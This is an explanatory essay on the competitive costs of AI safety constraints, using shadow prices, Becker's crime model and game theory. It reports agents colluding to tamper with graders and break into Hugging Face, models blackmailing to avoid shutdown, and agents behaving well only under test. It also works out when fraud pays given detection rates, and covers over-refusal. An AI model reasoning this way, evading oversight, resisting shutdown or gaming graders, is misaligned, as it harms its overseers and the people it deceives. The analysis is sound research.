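# Which AI safety constraints carry real competitive costs and which cost nothing

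## Five constraints and what competition rewards

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as writing and running code, sending messages, spending money, and handing work to other agents. Developers limit what their agents will do, and some of these limits are *constraints*, rules that forbid certain actions no matter how much the agent would gain from them. A *constrained agent* follows these rules. An *unconstrained agent* has the same abilities but breaks a rule whenever it gains by doing so, so it is still honest when honesty is to its advantage.

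People who work on AI safety have long worried that constrained agents will lose to unconstrained ones, and that competition will wear the constraints away. The worry has force only for a rule that forbids something profitable. A rule against actions that would have lost money anyway costs nothing to keep. So one has to ask about each rule separately, and five come up again and again:

- Refusing harmful tasks. The agent will not tell a user where to buy ransomware, the software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
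- Honesty. It will not trick the program that grades its work into recording a success.
- Respect for property and law. It will not break into another company's servers, even if something there would help with its task.
- No self-replication. It will not copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto a computer where nobody has authorised it to run.
- Acceptance of shutdown. It will not blackmail the engineer who is about to switch it off.

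Most of these examples are real incidents. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to buy ransomware (Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023). *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave each of about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task in a separate computing environment. The agents found a software registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grader. In other experiments that simulated deployments, models resorted to blackmail when something threatened their goals or their continued operation.

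Whether any of this *paid* depends on what one counts as pay.

### Money, users and copies

The *fitness* of an agent, or of a line of copies, is the rate at which it gains resources, users or copies relative to its rivals. These three often rise together, since users bring money and money buys the computers that run more copies. But a rule may also lower one and raise another.

Refusals may drive users to less restrictive competitors. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 with cautious safety limits that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer limits, and more people adopted them. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike gives this as an example of safety limits reducing market share, but notes that it is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways. A refusal can lose users and still save money.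 Suppose an image service with a million subscribers, each paying $100 a year, refuses to make pictures of real people, and 30,000 subscribers leave for a laxer rival. The service loses $3 million a year in revenue. If the pictures would have led to lawsuits costing an average of $5 million a year, the rule saves the service $2 million a year overall. It could still hurt a start-up whose investors look only at user numbers.

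What a market charges for also affects which behavior it rewards, sometimes in ways nobody planned. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which populations of twenty agents did 25 rounds of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free but every token of output (a word or part of one) cost one unit. Agents with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went broke. Accuracy began at 37 percent in both markets, then rose to 94 percent in the one that charged for wrong answers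 and fell to 10 percent in the one that charged for tokens.

The second market did not reward wrong answers, but tokens had become expensive, and the model needs them to multiply correctly. The average founding agent used 309 tokens a round, lost 209 units each time and would have been bankrupt by the fifth round. A safety constraint could presumably disappear for the same reason if keeping it takes time or tokens, even in a market that does not directly reward dropping it.

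### What survives and what dies

That experiment selected among prompts, while the underlying model never changed. Outside the laboratory, competition could select at four or more levels. An operator can stop one running copy of an agent and start another. A developer can retire a model, which stops every copy of it. Customers can abandon a product, which may combine several models with a prompt and some filters. The developer can go bankrupt. An action that helps at one of these levels may be ruinous at the next level up.

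Brennan and colleagues give an example of this. In every generation, copies of one agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and conduct in the other 20 percent, and within a generation the same action is rewarded for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* successors, and the others leave none.

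A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is the best a single copy can do. But a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, so its chance of lasting ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A lineage grows fastest if 80 percent of its copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct. It then multiplies by 0.8*m* in generations that reward the task and by 0.2*m* in generations that reward conduct, for a long-run factor of *m* × 0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or roughly 0.61*m* per generation. Yet each copy in this lineage succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

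A lineage that always chooses conduct also dies out the first time the environment rewards only the task, so a flat prohibition is optimal in this model only where the environment never rewards the forbidden action. The all-or-nothing reproduction is extreme, and Brennan and colleagues note that the best mixture changes once they relax it. The shared risk does carry over to real agents. If one copy's break-in leads the developer to withdraw the model, the copies that did nothing wrong stop running too.

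Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that this same shared risk can favour good behaviour. Copies that run on the same weights and infrastructure fail together, and people do much of the work of restoring them. If people restore the helpful systems first, helping people can speed up a lineage's long-run growth, even though it leaves the lineage with fewer copies in ordinary times. The advantage disappears if people cannot tell the helpful systems from the selfish ones, or if the systems learn to restore themselves.

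### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the best-known statement of the view that competition favours agents without scruples.

1. Natural selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of the three mentions genes.
2. AI agents meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new ones out of old ones, and some find many more users than others.
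3. The rules will vary along with everything else. Some companies will tell their agents not to break the law, and less responsible ones will tell theirs not to get caught breaking it.
4. Agents with the weaker rule will generally do better, because they "have more options". They may seldom break the law, but when a chance comes to do so profitably and unseen, they can take it.
5. Companies copy what works for their rivals. They also check their agents less as months go by without trouble. Deceptive and power-seeking agents therefore spread, and people gradually lose the means to stop them.

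The first two steps are hard to dispute, and they establish very little. Suppose that a share *p* of agents keeps some constraint and has fitness *w*_C, while the rest do not keep it and have fitness *w*_U. If copies resemble their originals, the share changes in each generation by

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*_C − *w*_U) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average fitness. (This is a special case of the Price equation, the general formula for selection on which Hendrycks relies.) Constrained agents dwindle if *w*_U is larger than *w*_C. If dropping the rule would not raise fitness, the constraint is *fitness-neutral* and selection does nothing to remove it. Lewontin's conditions leave open which of these holds for any particular rule.

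So the argument depends on the fourth step. That step is logically sound within limits, since the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller one. But the extra options may not be worth taking. The step also assumes that the agent never chooses badly and that others treat it the same whatever its options, when some might prefer to deal with an agent that visibly cannot cheat them. Hendrycks partly allows for this. One of his lax agents risks getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits, and he grants in an appendix that seeking power or self-preservation can sometimes reduce fitness.

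Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized the paper for relying on verbal arguments where a model would have been useful. Models have since appeared, including one that bears directly on honesty. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI systems that design their successors while people allocate resources among them. If deceiving the human evaluators increases a system's fitness beyond what its real ability would produce, selection increases both ability and deception. The result takes this benefit from deception as given.

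### The view that forbidden actions mostly lose money

Opponents of this argument look at what happens after an agent breaks a rule. In a *policed environment*, someone detects rule-breaking with some probability and then punishes the agent or cuts it off. Stolen money has to stay hidden, a cheated customer leaves, and a victim sues the developer. Where such enforcement works, these opponents argue, most of what the five constraints forbid would leave an unconstrained agent worse off.

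In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but they think dog breeding is a better comparison for AI because people decide which systems get built, released and copied. Breeders often kill a dog that attacks people, or keep it from reproducing. Dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, but the outcomes are very different. Commercial competition doesn't have to prevent people from selecting for safety. Airlines competed fiercely while flying became safer, because passengers, regulators and courts made accidents expensive. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

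Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argued that breeders also compete, so a company will pick whichever agent keeps it ahead, and artificial selection becomes, in effect, natural selection. He is right that competition limits a company's choice. But whether a company will pick rule-breaking agents still depends on whether they keep it ahead, which is in dispute.

His stronger point is that an agent that recognises tests could escape detection by behaving well only during them. Volkswagen did this with software that lowered its cars' emissions during the official test and let them rise on the road. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent must already be selfish to put on such an act, so the act cannot explain where selfishness comes from. That is a fair reply about origins, but it does not help much in judging how much of a competitive disadvantage a constraint is, because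 an agent that cheats only when unobserved has an advantage over an honest one however it acquired the habit.

The reassuring view also depends on enforcement, which is a burden on whoever does it. In the model of *Interactive Alignment* (2026), aligned agents police the others to their own disadvantage, and the arrangement is not evolutionarily stable. Customers are unreliable enforcers too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents it as reassuring that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic instead of domineering. That may help with the constraints on property and shutdown, but it undermines honesty because users reward a sycophant for telling them what they want to hear.

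The breeding argument also works less well for self-replication and shutdown than for the other three constraints. In an abstract that appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. An agent that copies itself freely and cannot be switched off has moved from the first to the second. Breeders can select against agents that try to escape, but their preferences matter little once an agent succeeds. Boudry and Friederich accept this and agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

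### The alignment tax

*Alignment tax* is the usual term for the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the EA Forum's summary, Christiano saw two options, getting developers to pay the tax or reducing it. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the opposite extreme, LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* notes, aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

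Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote his post, split the tax into three kinds. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline, which he proposes to measure by the extra computing needed to make up the loss. If the aligned model always needs two attempts to match the unaligned model's one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 percent (Leike puts it at 40, but that counts the first attempt as an extra one). A *development tax* is what the developer spends on alignment in staff, computing and human feedback. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI built on GPT-3, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that alignment causes. The alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3, and around three once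 the team could reuse its data and code.

The value lost by forbidding actions counts as part of the performance tax. The other two taxes cover the work of building an agent that reliably follows a rule, and a developer bears them even if the rule forbids nothing of value. For example, teaching a model never to steal may be expensive even though stealing would not have been profitable.

The performance tax itself has three parts. One is the side effects of training. InstructGPT's first version did worse than its predecessor on some question-answering and translation tests, though no constraint forbids translating. Another is *over-refusal*, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. DALL·E 2's limits seem to have had this effect. The third is the cost of the rule itself, which is the profit lost on actions the rule was meant to prevent. Economists call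 the gain from slightly loosening a rule the rule's shadow price.

The total tax can also be negative. On prompts from OpenAI's own users, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because the raw model had not been trained to help them. Leike cautions that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might add to the tax. He thought that even a 10 percent tax could be prohibitive for a company selling access to language models, since its customers can easily switch.

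### Evidence that could settle the matter

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which following a rule is a competitive disadvantage, but not whether those conditions hold in practice. Experiments on AI agents test this more directly. A researcher can give two agents the same model and the same shop to run, forbid one of them to lie, and compare how much money they make. However, the customers and police are usually simulated and may be easier to fool than real ones. Deployed models have real users and real prices, but they differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single rule, as in the DALL·E 2 comparison. Human firms have the longest record, with decades of data on businesses that evade the law and businesses that do more than it requires, but they differ from AI agents in that a firm cannot copy itself overnight and its owners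 can go to prison.

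## How to calculate what a constraint costs

The standard way economists calculate the cost of a constraint is to write down what someone is trying to maximise, solve that problem with the constraint in force, and then measure how much the best achievable result improves when they loosen the constraint slightly.

Suppose an agent that sells software by email earns 20*x* − *x*² dollars a day from sending *x* hundred emails, since every extra batch goes to less interested people and annoys more of them. Without a limit, the agent sends 1,000 emails (*x* = 10) and earns $100 a day. If a rule caps it at 600, it earns $84, so the rule costs $16 a day.

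Osborne, in *Optimization with inequality constraints*, writes the general problem as maximising *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ *c*. Here *f* is what the agent earns, *g* is how much it does of whatever the rule limits, and *c* is the limit. The Lagrangian puts all of this into one function:

*L*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − λ(*g*(*x*) − *c*)

The multiplier λ works like a charge on the limited activity, at the level where the agent would choose to stop at the limit. For the email agent, setting the slope of *L* to zero gives 20 − 2*x* − λ = 0, so at the cap of *x* = 6 the multiplier is 8. An agent with no cap that paid $8 for every hundred emails would also send 600.

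The same number is the rule's *shadow price*, the rate at which the agent's maximum earnings rise as the limit loosens. Raising the cap from 600 to 700 adds $7 a day, a little under $8 because each batch is worth less than the one before. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the name using a firm that makes goods from limited stocks of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit of it. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, a companion to Osborne's page, gives the example of a government inspector who offers to overlook a small violation, where the shadow price gives the largest bribe worth paying.

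A cap of 1,200 emails would change nothing, because the agent stops at 1,000 anyway. Its shadow price is zero. The general condition is

λ(*g*(*x**) − *c*) = 0,

where *x** is the agent's best permitted choice. Either the price is zero or the agent is right at the limit. This is *complementary slackness*, one of the conditions that carry the names of Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who published on them in 1950 (William Karush had established such results in 1939). A constraint *binds* if it forbids something the agent would otherwise have chosen.

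Most safety constraints are flat bans. If the permitted amount of fraud is zero, an agent that obeys is always exactly at the limit, whether or not it would gain by crossing it. The multiplier can still be zero in such cases, as Osborne's *Exercises on optimization with an equality constraint* shows. In one exercise, the government makes a firm use exactly 1,000 units of an input, and the firm will pay no bribe to avoid the requirement if it would have used 1,000 anyway. A spotless record therefore doesn't show what a ban costs an agent, because that depends on what the agent would have done without it.

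### Small steps and large ones

A shadow price measures the value of loosening a rule slightly, which can mislead when the rule bans theft or hacking. If any theft, whatever its size, carries an expected penalty of $50, stealing $5 loses $45 on average. Permission to steal a few dollars is then worthless, so the ban's shadow price is zero, even though stealing $5,000 would gain $4,950 on average.

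Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* shows that in a convex problem (roughly, one in which each further step in a direction adds no more than the last), a shadow price of zero normally means that no amount of loosening the constraint would help. Break-ins rarely meet this condition, because half a break-in gains the agent nothing and much of the risk comes with the first attempt. For a ban, the safer number is the difference between what the agent could gain with every action open to it and what it can gain with only the permitted ones.

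### Becker's model of crime

To fill in that difference for an illegal act, one needs to know when the act pays. The economist Gary Becker supplied the usual answer in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He set aside theories that criminals have unusual minds or motives and assumed that they choose as other people do, with different costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker defines the expected utility of an offence as

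*EU* = *pU*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence, *F* is the money value of the punishment and *U* turns money into utility. For an agent that cares only about average earnings, this simplifies to a test that one can do on the back of an envelope. The offence pays if

*Y* − *pF* > *A*,

where *A* is what the best legal alternative earns. Many discussions of AI crime forget about *A*. A fraud can make money every week and still be a mistake, because the agent could have spent the week on something better.

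Suppose an agent can earn $10 an hour from legal work or $14 an hour from fraud, and getting caught costs it $500 in fines, refunds and closed accounts. If the chance of detection is 2 percent an hour, fraud nets $14 − 0.02 × $500 = $4 an hour. An unconstrained agent would choose the legal work anyway, so a rule against fraud costs nothing. At 0.5 percent, fraud nets $11.50 and the rule costs $1.50 an hour. The rule costs money only when the chance of detection is below (14 − 10)/500, or 0.8 percent an hour.

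| Chance of detection per hour | Fraud nets per hour | Cost of the rule per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $14.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.5% | $11.50 | $1.50 |
| 0.8% | $10.00 | $0 |
| 2% | $4.00 | $0 |

Deterrence only has to give fraud a lower expected return than honest work, which is much easier than catching every fraudster. A detection rate of 2 percent an hour can therefore be enough, even though an agent could commit fraud for 34 hours and still have an even chance of going unnoticed.

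The detection rate needed to make compliance worthwhile depends on how much a violator gains relative to the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a company that handles personal data in India. Complying with the law costs it 100 million rupees a year, and a breach that the regulator detects and sanctions costs it 3.5 billion in penalties and lost reputation, so compliance is cheaper once the yearly chance of such a breach exceeds 2.9 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that agree to hold back their AI development, and its break-even chance of detection is about 32 percent over 12 months. The rate is higher because a successful secret head start gains a country nearly half as much as discovery would lose it. At that rate, 68 percent of secret attempts would still succeed, so making the attempts fail requires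 more detection than making them a bad bet.

Whether $1.50 an hour matters depends on whether earnings compound. If the same figures were monthly growth rates, the constrained agent would grow by 10 percent a month and the unconstrained one by 11.5 percent. If they started equal, the unconstrained agent would be about 38 percent larger after 24 months, since (1.115/1.10)²⁴ ≈ 1.38. The constrained agent's share of their combined size would fall from 50 to 42 percent in that time, and to 16 percent after ten years. The difference matters much less where businesses pay out their profits, because the rival's extra $1.50 doesn't add capacity.

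### Certainty, severity and empty pockets

An agent that maximises average earnings should not care whether it faces a 2 percent chance of losing $500 or a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10,000, because both cost it $10 an hour. Becker shows that offenders who dislike risk respond more to a harsher penalty, while offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction. In the estimates he cites for seven serious crimes in the United States, the chance of conviction usually mattered more. He concludes that the offenders liked risk and so accepted less from crime than they could have earned in safer legal work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also cites deterrence research for the claim that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity.

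None of this necessarily applies to AI agents, because their attitude to risk depends on how developers train them. Some may not do the calculation at all, or may do it only when prompted. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that mentioning a small and unlikely fine made many models less compliant.

Becker also noticed that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines, because policing costs money and raising a fine does not. But offenders can't pay more than they have. If the fraudulent agent runs from an account with $100 in it and has no owner whom a court can reach, a $500 penalty becomes a $100 penalty, and the break-even detection rate rises from 0.8 to 4 percent. At 2 percent detection, where the rule had cost nothing, fraud now nets $12 and the rule costs $2 an hour. For AI agents, the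 amount that can be collected may matter more than the size of the official fine. This is a reason to expect constraints to cost less for agents that belong to large companies than for agents with no clear owner.

### What a rule costs when breaking it would never pay

In the earlier example with a 2 percent detection rate and a solvent agent, fraud is always a bad idea, so the rule against it has no shadow price. The rule can still cost money.

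An agent applying a rule will misjudge some cases. If it mistakes 2 percent of its legal hours for fraud and refuses that work, it loses 2 percent of $10, or $0.20 an hour. This is over-refusal, and its frequency has to be measured. If the agent also spends 36 seconds of every hour checking that a job is legitimate, it loses another $0.10. Small running costs like these can determine which agents survive, as they did in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for every token.

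Conditions can also change. Perhaps there is a one-in-ten chance that the authorities will cut their budget and detection will fall to 0.5 percent. The unconstrained agent would then switch to fraud and gain $1.50 an hour. The constrained agent has given up that option, which is worth $0.15 an hour in expectation. A developer who can revise the rule gets some of that back, but a rule that the developer drops whenever it becomes expensive hardly constrains the agent.

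These three costs total $0.45 an hour, compared with $1.50 for the binding rule in the earlier example. Compounding growth can make them noticeable too. The misjudged cases alone would reduce monthly growth from 10 percent to 9.8 percent, leaving the agent about 4 percent behind after 24 months.

These costs need a different remedy, though. Police action won't reduce them, but a developer can cut most of them without permitting any fraud by training the agent to tell harmful jobs from harmless ones quickly. People who complain that safety makes a model worse are often describing these costs, so it would be a mistake to treat their complaints as evidence that fraud is profitable.

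Enforcers also penalize honest work by mistake. If each honest hour carries a 0.1 percent chance of a mistaken $500 penalty, honest work nets only $9.50, and detection of real fraud has to reach 0.9 percent before following the rule costs nothing. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows why a private company that polices its own platform may choose the wrong mix of penalties and audits. Audits cost the company money, while false accusations harm others, so it prefers the harshest penalty it can impose and the fewest audits that still deter cheating. Taking that harm into account can favour milder penalties and more audits. In the paper's main worked case, the best response to more profitable cheating is to detect more of it and keep the penalty the same.

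A ban on fraud also brings savings that offset these costs, because an unconstrained agent must work out whether each fraud would pay, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it commits fraud whenever it estimates the chance of detection at 0.5 percent, but in a fifth of those cases the true chance is 2 percent. It gains $1.50 an hour when it is right and loses $6 when it is wrong, so four gains cancel one loss. An agent that misjudges its chances one time in five therefore gains nothing from being free to commit fraud, and one that misjudges them more often would earn more under a flat ban. The claim that unconstrained agents do better because they have more options holds only if they judge those options well enough.

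### Shutdown, and losing every copy at once

Unlike a fine, which takes the same amount whatever an agent's prospects, a penalty that ends the agent takes away its future, so the loss is larger when its prospects are better. Becker calculated the cost of prison in a similar way, by adding an offender's forgone earnings to the value of lost freedom, so the same sentence costs more for someone who could have earned more outside.

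If an agent expects to work *N* more hours at $10 an hour, shutdown costs it about $10*N*. Fraud brings in an extra $4 an hour, so it pays only if the hourly chance of detection is below 0.4/*N*. With 10,000 hours left, that break-even rate is 0.004 percent, one two-hundredth of the rate under the $500 fine. With 50 hours left, shutdown and the fine deter equally well. With five hours left, the rate is about 8 percent, and an agent that knows its developer will replace it this evening has very little to lose. Extreme penalties also weaken what economists call marginal deterrence. If the punishment for a false invoice is already deletion, the agent risks nothing more by emptying the bank account.

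All of that assumes the agent is one continuing individual. When an operator can start another copy for a few cents, shutting one down does little harm to the copies as a group, and a $500 fine may do more. The harm is much greater if discovery leads to every copy being shut down at once, for example because the developer withdraws the model they all run on.

In a hypothetical example, a line of honest copies grows by 10 percent a month and a fraudulent line grows by 14 percent, but each month there is a 2 percent chance of a discovery that wipes out 83 percent of the fraudulent copies at once. The fraudulent line grows by 12.1 percent a month on average, but that average is pulled up by the few lines that escape discovery for years. Over a long period, the typical fraudulent line grows by a factor of 1.14 × 0.17^0.02 a month, which is about 1.10, so it grows about as fast as the honest one.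 If the same losses struck different copies at different times, the fraudulent line would grow by 12.1 percent a month. So when losses are correlated, a rule against fraud can carry no long-run competitive disadvantage even if fraud has the higher average growth rate. The shared risk in the model by Brennan and colleagues works in the same way.

If discovery deletes every copy, a line that takes the risk for long enough is certain to die out. With a 0.5 percent chance of discovery each month, the chance that this happens is 11 percent within 24 months and 45 percent within ten years. If a hundred unrelated developers each ran a fraudulent line, about 89 lines would still exist after 24 months, each 2.4 times the size of an honest competitor that started level with it. The risk of total loss therefore gives any one developer a strong reason to keep the rule, but it protects honest agents as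 a group much less.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) presents a well-known argument that agents with good values should not be at a disadvantage. Its name comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

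Christiano assumes that something similar holds for influence over the future. Whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, people with similar resources and aligned AI can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning they can decide later how to use it. If so, an unaligned AI that starts with 1 percent of the world's resources should end up with roughly 1 percent of the influence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. A rival with better goals can build the same factories and make the same deals, and the two differ only in what they finally do with the money (*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, 2025).

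A constraint rules out strategies that an agent could otherwise copy from its competitors. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore fails where a constraint binds, and the size of that failure is the constraint's cost. At a 2 percent detection rate, the unconstrained agent's best strategy is legal work, which a constrained agent can copy in full. At 0.5 percent, its best strategy is fraud, and the constrained agent falls behind by $1.50 an hour. Carlsmith makes a qualitative version of this point by separating the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good values at all, which technical alignment research tries to reduce, from the competitive disadvantage of the values themselves, such as a refusal to lie, cheat or steal. That disadvantage would remain even if the technical problem were completely solved.

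A constrained agent may still find a lawful strategy that does nearly as well. If renting a computer costs $2 an hour, a rule against stealing computer time can't cost the agent more than $2 for each hour it needs, because it could rent instead. A rule against unauthorised copying has a similar limit, as long as somebody will authorise and pay for the copies. Other constraints have no such limit. There may be no honest way to sell a worthless product, and an agent facing shutdown cannot buy more time, although it can try to be useful enough to keep running. An agent that defers to people may have to pass up strategies they don't understand, unless they give it an instruction as broad as "make money while leaving us in control".

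Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption can fail that don't involve rules of conduct. People with good values have frail human bodies to protect. They may also spend resources on keeping their values from drifting, or stop to reflect when a rival would not. He worries most about an agent that wants growth for its own sake and will use up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Two sides in an arms race can negotiate because both would prefer to spend less on weapons, but an agent that likes the race has no such common ground with its rivals. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition from such agents, and he acknowledges that the power to impose those limits could itself lead to tyranny or stagnation.

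Ordinary fraud is an easier problem. The fraudulent agent in the example doesn't value fraud for its own sake, so it will stop once the detection rate exceeds 0.8 percent, without anyone having to ban it from competing or change its goals.

### The numbers that theory lacks

These calculations depend on *p* and *F*, which theory can't supply. Even small errors can change the answer, since in the fraud example each tenth of a percentage point that the detection rate falls below break-even adds $0.50 an hour to the cost of the rule. Official penalties are written down, but detection rates are much harder to find because offences that nobody notices leave no record.

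Even a deliberate test would need a lot of data. A researcher who let an agent commit 1,000 hours of simulated fraud would expect five detections if the true detection rate were 0.5 percent an hour and eight if it were 0.8 percent. The rule costs $1.50 an hour at the first rate and nothing at the second. But an agent with a true rate of 0.5 percent would be caught eight or more times in about 13 percent of such tests.

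Real incidents are also hard to learn from. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) mathematically models the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, with attacking agents that weigh the benefits of an attack against the risk of detection. The record of the incident doesn't provide a way to measure that risk. The agents believed somebody would scrutinise their transcripts, but they could also see other agents attacking for days without consequences. According to the paper, agents able to learn from this would lower their estimate of the risk.

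An agent decides whether to commit fraud using its estimate of the detection rate, but its profit depends on the true rate. An agent that estimates 0.1 percent when the true rate is 2 percent will choose fraud and earn $6 an hour less than it could have earned honestly. Competition should eventually remove that agent, but only after its customers have lost their money.

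## Theories in which a visible constraint wins partners

Giving up an option can raise an agent's earnings, because customers and partners may treat the agent differently if they know what it won't do. Becker's calculation leaves out this effect, since in it a rule affects only the agent that keeps it.

*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) makes this argument about people. Someone who blushes when lying gets away with fewer lies, but people who know this will trust the blusher with business they would not offer to someone who can lie without showing it. A conscience can therefore work as a *commitment device*, a visible limit on one's future actions that changes how others behave.

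*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) gives an example in which Ann has 3 euros and can keep them or hand them to Bob. If she hands them over, they double to 6 and Bob decides how much to return. A selfish Bob would keep all 6, so Ann keeps her money and Bob gets nothing. If Ann knows that Bob's conscience will make him return 4, she hands the money over and ends up with 4 euros, and Bob has 2. Bob's conscience changes how Ann treats him and, if she can choose between several potential partners, also leads her to pick him.

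A visible constraint helps an agent because of how others respond to it, so being known as unreasonable may help too, just as being known for good behaviour does. Suppose Ann proposes how to split 4 euros, and neither gets anything if Bob refuses. If he would accept any positive amount, she offers him at most 1 euro. If she knows he would angrily reject anything below 2, she offers 2.

### Honest people and their imitators

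Frank's model uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game for studying the temptation to cheat. Two partners each choose to cooperate or cheat. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other 0. Each partner earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both cheat than if they both cooperate.

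Honest people in Frank's model cooperate even when nobody could punish them for cheating. They do well if they can recognise one another by outward signs of emotion, but checking those signs lowers their payoff. If checking takes off half a point, an honest person who checks finds an honest partner and earns 2.5, while one who doesn't check earns 3 only if the partner is honest. Once more than five-sixths of people are honest, checking isn't worthwhile, and cheats prosper until the honest share falls back to five-sixths. If checking takes off a full point, the balance is at two-thirds. In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's later book, Collins (2012) describes this kind of lasting mixture of honest people and cheats, but doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as Frank needs them to be.

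Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, points out that Frank's model contains honest people who look honest and cheats who look like cheats, but no cheats who look honest. Such mimics would receive all the benefits of trust and drive the honest people out. Koliofotis answers that a single emotion causes both the blush and the honest behaviour, so a person can't lose one and keep the other. But people are not very good at reading the signs. In an experiment in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, participants who chose their own partners picked those who intended to cheat more often than chance would predict, and were more likely to reject those who intended to cooperate.

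Software might solve the problem if a program could show that it has no way to cheat.

### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, modeled what would happen if people could buy such a program. Strangers meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, through AI agents. Each person first chooses between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Both cost the same. Each side sees which AI the other has chosen before they play.

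Ao and Wu's model has two types of people, and nobody can see which type a stranger is. Selfish people care only about their points. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which the model represents as a bonus *b* on top of the points. With the payoffs above and *b* = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a conditional cooperator, more than the 5 from cheating a cooperative partner.

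Without the moral AI, a conditional cooperator who expects the partner to cooperate with probability *q* values cooperating at 6*q* and cheating at 5*q* + (1 − *q*). Cooperating is better only if *q* is at least one half. Selfish people always cheat, so cooperation is impossible unless at least half the population are conditional cooperators. If only 40 percent are, everybody cheats and earns 1 point.

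Suppose one conditional cooperator in that population gets the moral AI. Other conditional cooperators can see that this partner is certain to cooperate, so they cooperate too. The adopter gets an outcome worth 6 in 40 percent of meetings and 0 in the rest, an average of 2.4 instead of 1. Others then adopt the moral AI, but each new adopter makes the unconstrained AI more attractive, because users of the unconstrained AI can cooperate safely with moral-AI users and protect themselves against everyone else. Adoption stops at 28 percent of the population, where both AIs are worth 2.4 to a conditional cooperator.

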